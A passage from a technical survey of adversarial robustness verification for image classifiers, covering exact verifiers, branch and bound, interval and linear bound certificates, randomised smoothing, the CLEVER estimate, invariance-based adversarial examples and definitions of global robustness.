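If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes linear and quick to solve, but it also admits some combinations of values that the network can never produce. The resulting bound is often tighter than the one from interval arithmetic. In the example with ε = 0.2, the relaxed constraints give p ≤ 0.5(u − v) + 0.2 and q ≤ 0.5(v − u) + 0.2. Adding them gives p + q ≤ 0.4, so the score is at least 0.1 and the proof needs no split. In larger networks, the relaxed bound is usually too loose to complete the proof alone.

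Tight values of L and U show which units are stable. Tjeng and colleagues first compute them by interval arithmetic, then use slower linear programming only for units not yet shown to be stable. They also drop any class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest possible score. Their verifier found minimal perturbations 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex and handled networks with over 100,000 units. For one MNIST classifier and an l-infinity budget of 0.1, it found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none.

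### Branch and bound

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes a general scheme that includes several earlier verifiers as special cases. The scheme looks for the lowest margin that the network can reach within the budget:

1. Pick a region, starting with the whole set of allowed inputs, and split it into parts.
2. For each part, compute a lower bound on the margin, for instance from relaxed constraints.
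3. Evaluate the network at some point in the part, which gives an upper bound on the lowest margin.
4. Discard every part whose lower bound is above zero, and repeat with those that remain.

A point with a negative margin is a counterexample and ends the search. If no parts remain, the network is robust at this budget. An attack is a good way to choose the points in the third step, so most verifiers run one first.

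The parts can come from halving an input's range or from fixing a unit as on or off. Halving ranges works well for the five inputs of the collision-avoidance networks, but in an image with 784 pixels, narrowing one pixel's range barely improves the bounds. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) splits on the units instead. This method worked on convolutional networks and high-dimensional inputs on which earlier methods often failed.

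### From yes-or-no answers to a radius

A verifier that checks one budget at a time can still find the radius by binary search. The search keeps a lower limit, up to which the verifier has proved robustness, and an upper limit, where it has a counterexample. Each step tests the budget halfway between them and, depending on the result, moves one of the limits to that budget. In the small example, suppose an attack has found a label change at a distance of 0.4. The verifier proves robustness at 0.2 and then finds a counterexample at 0.3, so the radius, which is in fact 0.25, lies between them.

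Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, ran this search with Reluplex until the limits were less than 0.001 apart. They used the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack as the first upper limit. The search needs fewer queries when the attack finds a smaller distance. Starting from 0.042, six halvings are enough. Distances in l1 start much higher, so they need more halvings, and measuring them also adds a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels.

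### How close attacks come to the true minimum

Carlini, Katz and colleagues used an MNIST network with three layers of 24 units and an adversarially trained version of it. The original network labelled 97% of digits correctly. They tried all nine wrong labels for each of 10 test images, which made 90 runs per network and norm. The table covers the runs that finished.

| Network and norm | Runs finished | Average distance, attack | Average distance, exact | Average reduction per run |
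|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, l1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, l-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The finished runs were not typical, because Reluplex mostly finished where the boundary was close. The attack's average distance was 0.063 over all 90 l-infinity runs on the ordinary network, so it must have been about 0.078 in the 52 unfinished runs. Each run also covered only one wrong label, while an image's robustness radius is the smallest of its distances to all nine wrong labels.

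Many runs had errors well above the average, with the exact adversarial example 30% or 40% closer to the original image than the attack's. For a digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the reduction in distance ranged from 21% to 47% depending on the target label. The attack had stopped in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards the exact solution, the same attack found that solution, but random first steps did not help much.

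Exact distances also make it possible to test adversarial training without relying on the quality of any attack. On the 35 l-infinity runs that finished for both networks, the average exact distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. So the training had moved the boundary away from these images, not just made attacks fail. But the distance did not increase for every image and target. It fell in 7 of the 35 runs, by 12.8% on average.

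The adversarially trained network was also easier to verify, and the researchers could not explain why. They had suspected that its units switched state less often between an image and its adversarial example, but found no significant difference.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, made a much larger comparison. They trained nine small networks for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10, using three designs and three training methods. Each network had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They ran the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues and seven attacks, one of which only adds random noise, on over 2,200 images from each dataset. They kept the smallest l-infinity distance that any attack found.

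With settings chosen for strength, the pool overestimated the exact distance by an average of 4.09% for MNIST and 2.21% for CIFAR-10. With faster settings, the averages were 4.65% and 2.04%. With the strong settings, the error was smaller than one grey level (1/255) for 80% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images. The exact distance was also close to a linear function of the pool's distance, with an average R² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit).

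The strong attacks and the exact runs took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, roughly one for each pair of image and network. The faster attacks took about eight hours in all on a desktop computer. Where a small error is acceptable, a pool of attacks is clearly the better choice on networks like these. However, Marro and Lombardi left out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the verifier did not reach an exact answer, and attacks may do worse on those. The networks were also far smaller than those in practical use, and with ordinary training they reached at most 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

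### Why no known method is always fast

Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, and Marro and Lombardi proved the same for adversarial perturbations in particular. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and checking an adversarial example takes only a forward pass. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no known method solves any of them quickly in every case.

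The proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Because ReLU networks can compute such formulas, Marro and Lombardi can build one whose label changes within the budget exactly when the formula can be true. A fast method for finding perturbations would therefore solve the logic problem too. The opposite task, proving that there is no label-changing perturbation, is coNP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but there is no known way to write proofs of robustness that are always short enough to check quickly.

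Finding parameters that make a network robust is harder still, even if it only has to be robust at a single image. The parameters must work against every allowed perturbation, so each candidate set has to be verified anew. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no algorithm could do this efficiently, even one that could solve NP-complete problems instantly. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this difference in difficulty helps explain why new attacks so often break new defences.

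These results all concern the worst case. They rely on networks built to encode logic problems, and trained networks may be easier.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on the same queries since 2020. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools, up from the seven that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked a year earlier in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with linear bounds computed on a graphics processor, won in both years. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent.

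Each robustness query in the competition fixes an image and the allowed changes, so the answer is a proof or a counterexample for those changes, not the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. The table gives the winner's results on four sets of image networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
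| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

On the first three sets, the tools had 100 seconds per query, and the designers had removed images that a basic bound could settle, so the shares understate what the tools can do on ordinary test images. Some of the VGG16 queries let only one pixel change, which leaves most of the network stable, so that result is less impressive than it looks. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but the tools left far more of their queries undecided, partly because transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

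Training makes a large difference too. Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet using a method meant to make them easier to verify. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. It left 5% of the 60,000 queries undecided, and 14% on the worst network. Current verifiers can therefore settle most queries at small budgets on networks with a few million parameters, if the networks were trained to make verification easier.

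### When a proof fails on the deployed network

Verifiers have bugs, so a reported proof can be false. To catch such errors, the competition includes queries with known answers. One set turns 100 logical formulas into networks, half of them with a solution and half without, and the organisers penalised one simple tool for 14 wrong answers on it. When the answer isn't known, a false proof can go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, 77 more than the winner. The designers had removed most images with known counterexamples from that set, and they warn that it may not expose false proofs.

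Even a correct proof may not apply to the network in use, because most proofs concern exact arithmetic, but computers round. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its additions. In the usual 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. A network adds many numbers in every layer, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of images processed together. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the deployed network is therefore a different function from the one in the proof.

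To show how far the two can differ, they added units to an MNIST network. These units compute sums of this kind and switch on a hidden behaviour when the result changes. One of the resulting networks, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, labelled 98.11% of test digits correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it processed the same digits one at a time.

Szász and colleagues then tested ten set-ups of well-known verifiers, including versions of α,β-CROWN. Every one missed the hidden behaviour in at least two networks, one where it depended on numerical precision and one where only a few orders of addition triggered it. In the second network, the behaviour never appeared in the eight environments they tried, but it could in others. Interval arithmetic gives valid bounds if it follows the exact order of operations, precision and rounding of a deployment that never varies, but few deployments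 are so predictable.

These networks were built deliberately. In a network with ordinary training, rounding mostly matters for inputs very close to the decision boundary, which is where a minimal perturbation lands. The 2026 competition had a rule for such cases. If a counterexample works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in the network's outputs, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not refute another tool's proof.

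### One image per proof

The bounds that make exact verification practical hold only near the chosen image. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction by computing bounds for all possible images and adding the limit around x only afterwards. These bounds can be reused for every image, but they leave many more units unstable. The number of cases the solver explored per image rose from about 2 to 650, and the average time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not counting an hour to compute the reusable bounds.

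The final proof covers only the inputs within the budget around x. An exact search showing that one digit's radius is 0.05 gives no lower bound on the radius of a digit outside that range, even for the same network. The verifier has to compute new bounds and search the cases again for each new image.

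## Certificates: guaranteeing a safe distance around one image

A complete verifier can run for minutes on one image without finishing. Many methods instead compute a distance within which the label cannot change, though the true radius may be larger.

### Carrying ranges through the network

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which applies interval arithmetic layer by layer. If a layer has weights W and offsets b, and its inputs have midpoints μ and half-widths r, its outputs have

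midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. The whole calculation costs about as much as two forward passes.

Take a network with two inputs, u and v, two hidden units and two classes, A and B:

h₁ = max(0, u + v), h₂ = max(0, u − v),

f_A = 2h₁, f_B = h₁ + h₂ + 0.2.

At x = (0.5, 0.4) the scores are 1.8 and 1.2, so the label is A and the margin is 0.6. With an l-infinity budget of 0.2, the sum u + v can move up to 0.4 either way from 0.9, so h₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.3. The difference u − v lies between −0.3 and 0.5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. Score A is then at least 1.0 and score B at most 2.0, so the margin is at least −1.0. Because this lower bound is negative, it does not prove that the label stays A.

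This bound is loose partly because it uses the lowest h₁ for class A and the highest h₁ for class B. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, avoid this by merging the last layer with the subtraction. The margin is then f_A − f_B = h₁ − h₂ − 0.2, which is at least 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.2. This bound is better, but it is still negative and so not a proof. It combines the lowest h₁, which requires a small u, with the highest h₂, which requires a large u.

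For a general budget ε, the merged bound is 0.6 − 4ε, so IBP certifies this input up to a distance of 0.15, half the true radius of 0.3. Without the merging, it would certify only up to 0.075. In a deep network with ordinary training, impossible combinations of this kind accumulate from layer to layer, and the ranges soon become too wide to use.

### Lines instead of ranges

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds each unit between two straight lines instead of two numbers, so the bounds reflect how each unit depends on the inputs.

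In the example, h₁ is on throughout the budget, so it equals u + v. The input of h₂ runs from −0.3 to 0.5, and over that range the ReLU lies below the line joining its two end points:

h₂ ≤ 0.625 · (u − v + 0.3).

Putting both into the margin gives

margin ≥ 0.375u + 1.625v − 0.3875.

The right-hand side is linear and equals 0.45 at x, so the calculation for linear classifiers applies. Its weights have an l1 norm of 2, so a change of 0.2 per input can lower it by at most 0.4. The margin is therefore at least 0.05, and the label cannot change within this budget. Repeating the calculation for other budgets certifies distances up to about 0.216.

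When a unit raises the margin, the method needs a line below the ReLU instead. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 works. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN sets the lower slope separately for each unit to keep the area between the line and the ReLU small. For a range from −0.3 to 0.5, a slope of 1 gives an area of 0.045, compared with 0.075 for Fast-Lin's slope of 0.625. Zhang and colleagues report certified distances up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's.

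In a deeper network, CROWN starts from the scores and works backwards, replacing each layer's units with lines until only the inputs remain. It first needs the input range of every hidden unit, which it finds in the same way. CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 units. It also works for units with smooth curves, such as the sigmoid.

### Robust images without a certificate

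At a budget of 0.25, the example network is robust because its margin never falls below 0.1. CROWN's lower bound on the margin is −0.1, so the method can only return "unknown". The linear bound is lowest at (0.25, 0.15), where it allows h₂ to be 0.3 although the unit's real output is 0.1. CROWN would also return "unknown" if a real counterexample existed, which is why such methods are called incomplete.

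The share of images that an incomplete method certifies is thus a lower bound on robust accuracy, and how far it falls below the true value depends on both the network and the method. In one MNIST case in *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026), a slow method based on semidefinite programming certified 22% of the images. Running a fast linear method first, and the slow one only on the remaining images, raised the share to 36% and cut the time from 156 minutes to 72. The slow method's bounds are tighter in theory, so it should have certified all of these images alone, but its solver did not converge on some of them. The upper limit on robust accuracy was 48%, so 12% of the images remained undecided.

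A proof can also fail to apply to the deployed network for reasons other than rounding. For example, if the verifier's copy pads images differently, the certificate is valid for a different network. *TorchLean*, a 2026 system by George, Cruden and colleagues, addresses this by using a single definition in the proof checker Lean both to run the network and to check its IBP and CROWN certificates.

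### Training for the bound

Since the bounds are loose on ordinary networks, researchers train networks on which they are tight. Gowal and colleagues compute, for each training image, the worst scores that IBP allows: the lower end of the range for the correct class and the upper end for every other class. Their loss is

κ · (loss on the real scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst scores).

Training starts with κ = 1 and a budget of zero, then gradually lowers κ to ½ and raises the budget. Training is unstable without this schedule. IBP has worked better for training than tighter bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to IBP's smoothness, which makes the loss easier to minimise.

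IBP training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Newer methods reduce this drop by combining IBP with an attack. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the loss under an attack, which is at most the true worst-case loss, and the IBP loss, which is at least the true worst-case loss. SABR finds a perturbed image with an attack and computes IBP ranges only for a small box around it. CC-Dist, De Palma's method, combines attack and IBP scores and also trains the network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained "teacher" network.

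Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and that have a certificate at the stated budget. The table gives some of the best results from 2026, all for l-infinity budgets. A complete verifier, run with a time limit, made the final check of each image.

| Images and budget | Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 98.5% | 94.0% | Kaulen and colleagues |
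| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 51.0% | 35.4% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.6% | 14.1% | De Palma |

The first four rows come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), in which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos retuned old and new methods with the same search procedure. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, plain IBP did about as well as its successors. Gowal and colleagues had reached 32% there in 2018, so this family of methods has gained about three points in eight years. Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound do better at this budget. The gain at 2/255 is larger, from 56% with well-tuned IBP to 64.5%.

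These figures are somewhat better than they should be because Kaulen and colleagues followed common practice in the field and chose the training settings that did best on the test images. When they used held-out training images to choose the settings instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse.

De Palma's comparison of teachers and students shows how far certified accuracy can be from resistance to attacks. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, 73.3% of test images withstood AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, on the teacher network and 70.7% on the student. With up to 600 seconds per image, the verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 images for the teacher and 64.4% for the student. The teacher may well be more robust than the student, but the verifier could prove almost none of that robustness in the time allowed.

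### Voting under noise

Randomised smoothing, as described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), turns any base classifier f into a new classifier g without analysing the network. To label x, g makes many copies of it, adds separately drawn Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of each copy, and returns the label that f gives most often.

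Suppose f returns the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then no change with an l2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

alters the label that g gives. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normal random variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values are 2.33 and −2.33, and R is about 1.16.

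The proof bounds how many votes the top class could lose after a shift. The noisy copies of x form a cloud, and a perturbation moves the whole cloud. The proof assumes only that f returns the top class on 99% of the original cloud. In the worst case, the other 1% lies behind a flat boundary, perpendicular to the shift and 2.33 standard deviations from x, a distance of 1.16. Moving the cloud that far puts its centre on the boundary, and the vote is tied. Any other arrangement leaves the top class with at least as many votes. Since f could be the worst case, no larger radius can be guaranteed from these two probabilities alone.

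For a neural network, p_A has to be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee is statistical. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on its probability. They assigned all the remaining probability to the runner-up, and abstained if the lower bound was not above one half. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies agree.

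The certificate applies only to g. The base network f may still change its label after a tiny change to x, so certifying g and then deploying f gives no guarantee. Deploying g requires a vote for every image. On ImageNet, a vote over 100 copies of the image took 0.15 seconds and ended in an abstention for 12% of images, while computing a certificate took 110 seconds.

More noise allows larger certified radii but obscures more of the image. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled 67% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it labelled 44% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 12% at a radius of 3. A change of length 1 can take one colour value from zero to full brightness, or shift 1,000 values by 8 levels out of 255. In 2019, smoothing was the only certification method that had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

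### CLEVER, an estimate without a guarantee

The safe radius of a large network can also be estimated from how steeply its scores change near the image. Dividing the margin by its steepest slope in the neighbourhood gives a valid lower bound on the radius, but finding that slope is intractable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) proposed the CLEVER score, which measures the slope at random points near the image and estimates the maximum using extreme value theory, the statistics of record values. The score is practical to compute for large ImageNet networks, and its ranking of networks was in line with the distances that strong attacks found.

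Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Consider a network that first rounds every pixel to one of a few levels. Its slope is zero at almost every point, so sampling the slope at random points suggests that no perturbation, however large, could change the label. Yet the label may change as soon as a few pixels cross a rounding threshold. The same gradient masking misleads attacks, and it biases both measurements towards too large a radius.

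In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied with a version that replaces such a step with a differentiable approximation when computing slopes, as attackers do. This handles only the masking that an analyst has noticed. The result is still an estimate, and Zhang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CLEVER, state that the score is not a certified lower bound.

### When the right label changes inside the ball

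A certified label is stable but can still be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer while the classifier is running, and that no current approach comes close. Certified accuracy partly addresses this by not counting test images that the network mislabels. It still depends on the assumption that the correct label of the unaltered image remains correct for every altered version within the budget.

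A classifier that always returns "3" has an unlimited radius at every image. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use such a classifier as the extreme case of a more general failure, the invariance-based adversarial example. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, because the change to the image alters the correct label but not the network's prediction.

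To build such examples from MNIST digits, they searched the training images of other classes for a close match, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then altered the digit to look more like the match, and 40 people labelled the results. With an l-infinity budget of 0.3, the most common human label changed for 21 of 100 digits, or 14 if 70% of viewers had to agree on the new label. When the attack could change any pixel completely but had to change few of them, the most common label changed for 55 digits, or 48 under the 70% rule. The successful examples from this attack differed from the original in about 26 of 784 pixels.

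Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, took this to a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits within that budget, the network kept the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people on 63%. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. People had changed their own label for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a classifier that never changed its label would have scored exactly the same. The proof behind the certificates is correct. The trouble is that a budget of 0.4 includes images of other digits. (At 0.5, every digit can become the same uniform grey.)

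Training for robustness appears to make this failure worse. The 2019 experiment left this unclear for l-infinity changes, because the undefended network also matched human labels on none of the successful examples. In the 2020 experiment, at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network matched human labels on 33% of the successful examples and an adversarially trained one on none. In a series of networks trained with increasing budgets, agreement with human labels fell as the budget rose. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training helped, but networks trained for large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

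Tramèr and colleagues argue that every budget allows at least one of two failures, because a norm measures the size of a change and not whether it matters. If the budget is small enough to exclude every image of another class, the network may still react to larger changes that mean nothing. If the budget is larger, a robust network has to ignore some changes that matter. A distance that always matched human judgement would solve this, but they prove that constructing one is as hard as classifying perfectly, because one could then label every image correctly by copying the label of its nearest known example.

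This affects MNIST results that researchers still report. The 94% in the table is for a budget of 0.3. Within that budget, an automatic search found a differently labelled digit for 21% of test images. If those 100 digits are typical, at least 15% of test images count towards the certified accuracy even though the network provably mislabels another image within their budget. Under the stricter rule for human agreement, the figure is at least 8%.

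There is less evidence for photographs. Jacobsen and colleagues show a picture in which replacing a tennis ball with a strawberry is a smaller l2 change (23.2) than adding nearly invisible noise (24.3). Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which l-infinity changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and an ImageNet example in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain. These cases show that the mismatch between norms and meaning occurs in photographs as well as digits. But the changes are much larger than those covered by current certificates for photographs, which are 8/255 or less in the table. Even the largest l2 radius in the smoothing results, 3, is only enough to change a patch of 5 by 5 pixels by about a third of the brightness range.

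## Why one image's radius says little about other images

Attacks, exact searches and certificates all measure how far one image is from the decision boundary. Results for a thousand images therefore do not establish a claim about every input, such as that every 28-by-28 greyscale image has an l-infinity radius above 0.1. Even if all thousand have radii above 0.1, an untested image may have a smaller radius, which would refute the claim.

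An adversarial example for one photograph shows that the decision boundary passes close to that photograph, but not that it passes close to any other.

### What carries over to a nearby image

A radius does carry over to images that are very close. Let y be an image at distance s from x, with s smaller than r(x). Any image z that is less than r(x) − s away from y is less than r(x) away from x, because the direct route from x to z is never longer than the route through y. So z has the same label as x, and so does y. It follows that

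r(y) ≥ r(x) − s.

This bound holds in every norm and for every classifier, but it gives no information once s reaches r(x), because the right-hand side is then zero or negative. For example, a handwritten 3 might have an l-infinity radius of 0.05. In almost any other 3, a stroke covers some pixel that is blank in the first, so the distance between the two images is close to 1, about 20 times the distance at which the bound stops being informative.

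If x and y have different labels, each one's radius limits how large the other's can be. The straight line from x to y keeps x's label for at least the first r(x) of its length and has y's label for at least the last r(y), so the two radii add up to at most s, the distance between x and y. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) state the consequence for a fixed budget in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, which is that two inputs with different labels that are both robust at ε are more than 2ε apart.

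### A network with one narrow weak spot

Without further knowledge of the network, no lower bound can be better than r(x) − s. A ReLU network with three units shows this. Its input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the sign of its score f is the label:

h(x) = max(0, x − 0.70) − 2·max(0, x − 0.71) + max(0, x − 0.72),

f(x) = 1 − 200·h(x).

The function h is zero up to 0.70, rises to 0.01 at 0.71, and is back at zero from 0.72 onwards. The score is therefore 1 except between 0.70 and 0.72, where it dips to −1 at 0.71. The label flips only between 0.705 and 0.715.

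At x = 0.2 the radius is 0.505, and at x = 0.70 it is 0.005. The two inputs are 0.5 apart, so the bound for the second is 0.505 − 0.5 = 0.005, which equals its actual radius. All three units output zero and the score is 1 at both inputs, so nothing the network computes there distinguishes them.

Suppose an analyst checks ten evenly spaced inputs from 0.05 to 0.95. The smallest radius is 0.035, at 0.75, so all ten are robust at a budget of 0.03. The results would be the same if the dip were centred on 0.31, or if there were no dip.

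The same construction works for images. Choose an image c and a small distance η, and subtract a large multiple of

max(0, η − ‖x − c‖), with the distance in l-infinity,

from the score of the class that wins at c. This term is zero for every image at a distance of η or more from c, so the network changes only near c. ReLU units can compute the term exactly, because |a| = max(a, −a) and max(a, b) = max(0, a − b) + b. (Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, use these identities to write robustness properties themselves as small networks.) So if a set of local proofs leaves any gap in the domain, there is a second ReLU network for which all the same proofs hold and which gives a different label somewhere in the gap.

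A bound for the whole domain can also be a poor estimate of the radius at a single input. The Lipschitz constant of f is 200, which certifies a radius of 1/200 = 0.005 at every input with a score of 1. This is the true radius at the input 0.70, but the true radius at 0.2 is about a hundred times larger.

Trained networks are more sensitive at some inputs than at others. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to bound how much a collision-avoidance network's scores could change at five arbitrary inputs, allowing input changes of up to 0.018. The largest possible change in any score was below 0.01 at three of the inputs, between 0.01 and 0.02 at a fourth, and between 0.02 and 0.03 at the fifth.

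### Too many neighbourhoods to check

Covering the whole domain with local proofs would take an impractically large number of them. The images within an l-infinity distance of 0.1 of a given image form a cube with sides of length 0.2, or shorter where it meets the limits on pixel values. For MNIST-sized images, the whole domain has volume 1 and each cube has a volume of at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴, so covering the domain takes at least 5⁷⁸⁴ cubes, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. For CIFAR-10 images and a distance of 8/255, the same calculation gives at least (255/16)³⁰⁷² cubes, or about 10³⁶⁹⁴.

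Proofs for all 10,000 MNIST test images would cover at most one part in 10⁵⁴⁴ of the domain. Rounding pixels to 256 levels makes the number of possible images finite, but barely changes the number of neighbourhoods needed to cover them.

Almost all of these images look like static, and it is reasonable to care about robustness only on images that a classifier might really receive. But a proof about all such realistic images needs a formal description of them. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, write that their method could in theory be restricted to meaningful inputs, but that a formal description of those generally does not exist. They therefore require robustness on noise as well, which is more than a user needs. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the more common solution, in which designers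 use the neighbourhoods of a test set because nobody can define the full set of relevant neighbourhoods.

For simpler inputs, explicit rules can sometimes describe a class and guarantee that the network classifies its members correctly. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) looks for such rules for networks that detect anomalies in histograms for a space application. The rules are constraints such as upper limits and ranges for weighted sums. The researchers found constraints that worked for some classes of one anomaly, though these could leave out a few of the real histograms. They found none for another class of that anomaly or for any class of a second anomaly. It would be far harder to write such rules for "photograph of a cat".

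### Why a useful classifier cannot be robust everywhere

The most direct way to extend local robustness to a whole domain is to require it at every input:

for all x and x′ in the domain, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then x and x′ get the same label.

If the domain is the full range of pixel values, only a classifier that gives every image the same label can keep each image's label unchanged under all perturbations of size up to ε. Any image can be faded into any other in steps of at most ε. Each step must preserve the label, so the first and last images have the same label. No pixel can change by more than 1, so at an l-infinity budget of 0.1, ten steps are enough to turn any image into any other. A classifier that tells a particular 3 from a particular 7 must change its label in at least one of those ten steps.

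The direct definition counts a change of label as a failure even where no label is right or wrong. For example, an image halfway between a 3 and a 7 may be a smudge that people would call neither.

With 256 brightness levels, the argument works for any budget of at least 1/255, the smallest possible step. With a smaller budget, no two different images are close enough for the condition to apply, so every classifier satisfies it.

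The argument fails if the domain has gaps wider than ε. If a domain contained only real 3s and 7s, and every 3 were more than ε from every 7, a classifier could tell them apart and still satisfy the condition. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes two fairness verifiers that rely on such gaps. The verifiers' inputs include categories, and inputs from different categories never count as close, whereas pixel values have no such gaps.

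### Definitions that a useful classifier can meet

Any workable definition of global robustness has to let labels change somewhere, and researchers disagree about where. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists several meanings of the term and concludes that the field still lacks a precise definition. Some researchers use it for statistics on the radii of test images, although these statistics do not cover a whole domain.

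Most robustness definitions that cover a whole network compare two inputs that can both vary. As Boetius and Leue explain, a local property has a fixed image with a known label, so a single misclassified input near that image is a counterexample. Without a fixed image, a counterexample has to be a pair of inputs.

**Limiting the change in the scores.** Katz and colleagues allow labels to change but not scores to jump. For a region D of the input space, they require that

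for all x and x′ in D with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, every class score changes by less than β.

The region can be the whole domain. This definition also works near the decision boundary, where a tiny change may swap the top two scores. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses a version that limits one chosen score.

The definition does not directly guarantee that labels stay the same. In the three-unit network, changing the input by 0.002 never changes the score by more than 0.4, but it can flip the label near 0.705. An input with a margin of at least 2β does keep its label if the winning score falls by less than β and every other score rises by less than β. The value of β can't be interpreted without knowing typical margins, because rescaling the scores changes β but not the boundary.

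**Leaving out uncertain inputs.** Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen ask for unchanged labels, but only where the network's margin is at least some threshold t. A classifier meets their definition for class c if

for every x labelled c with margin(x) ≥ t, every allowed perturbation of x still gets label c.

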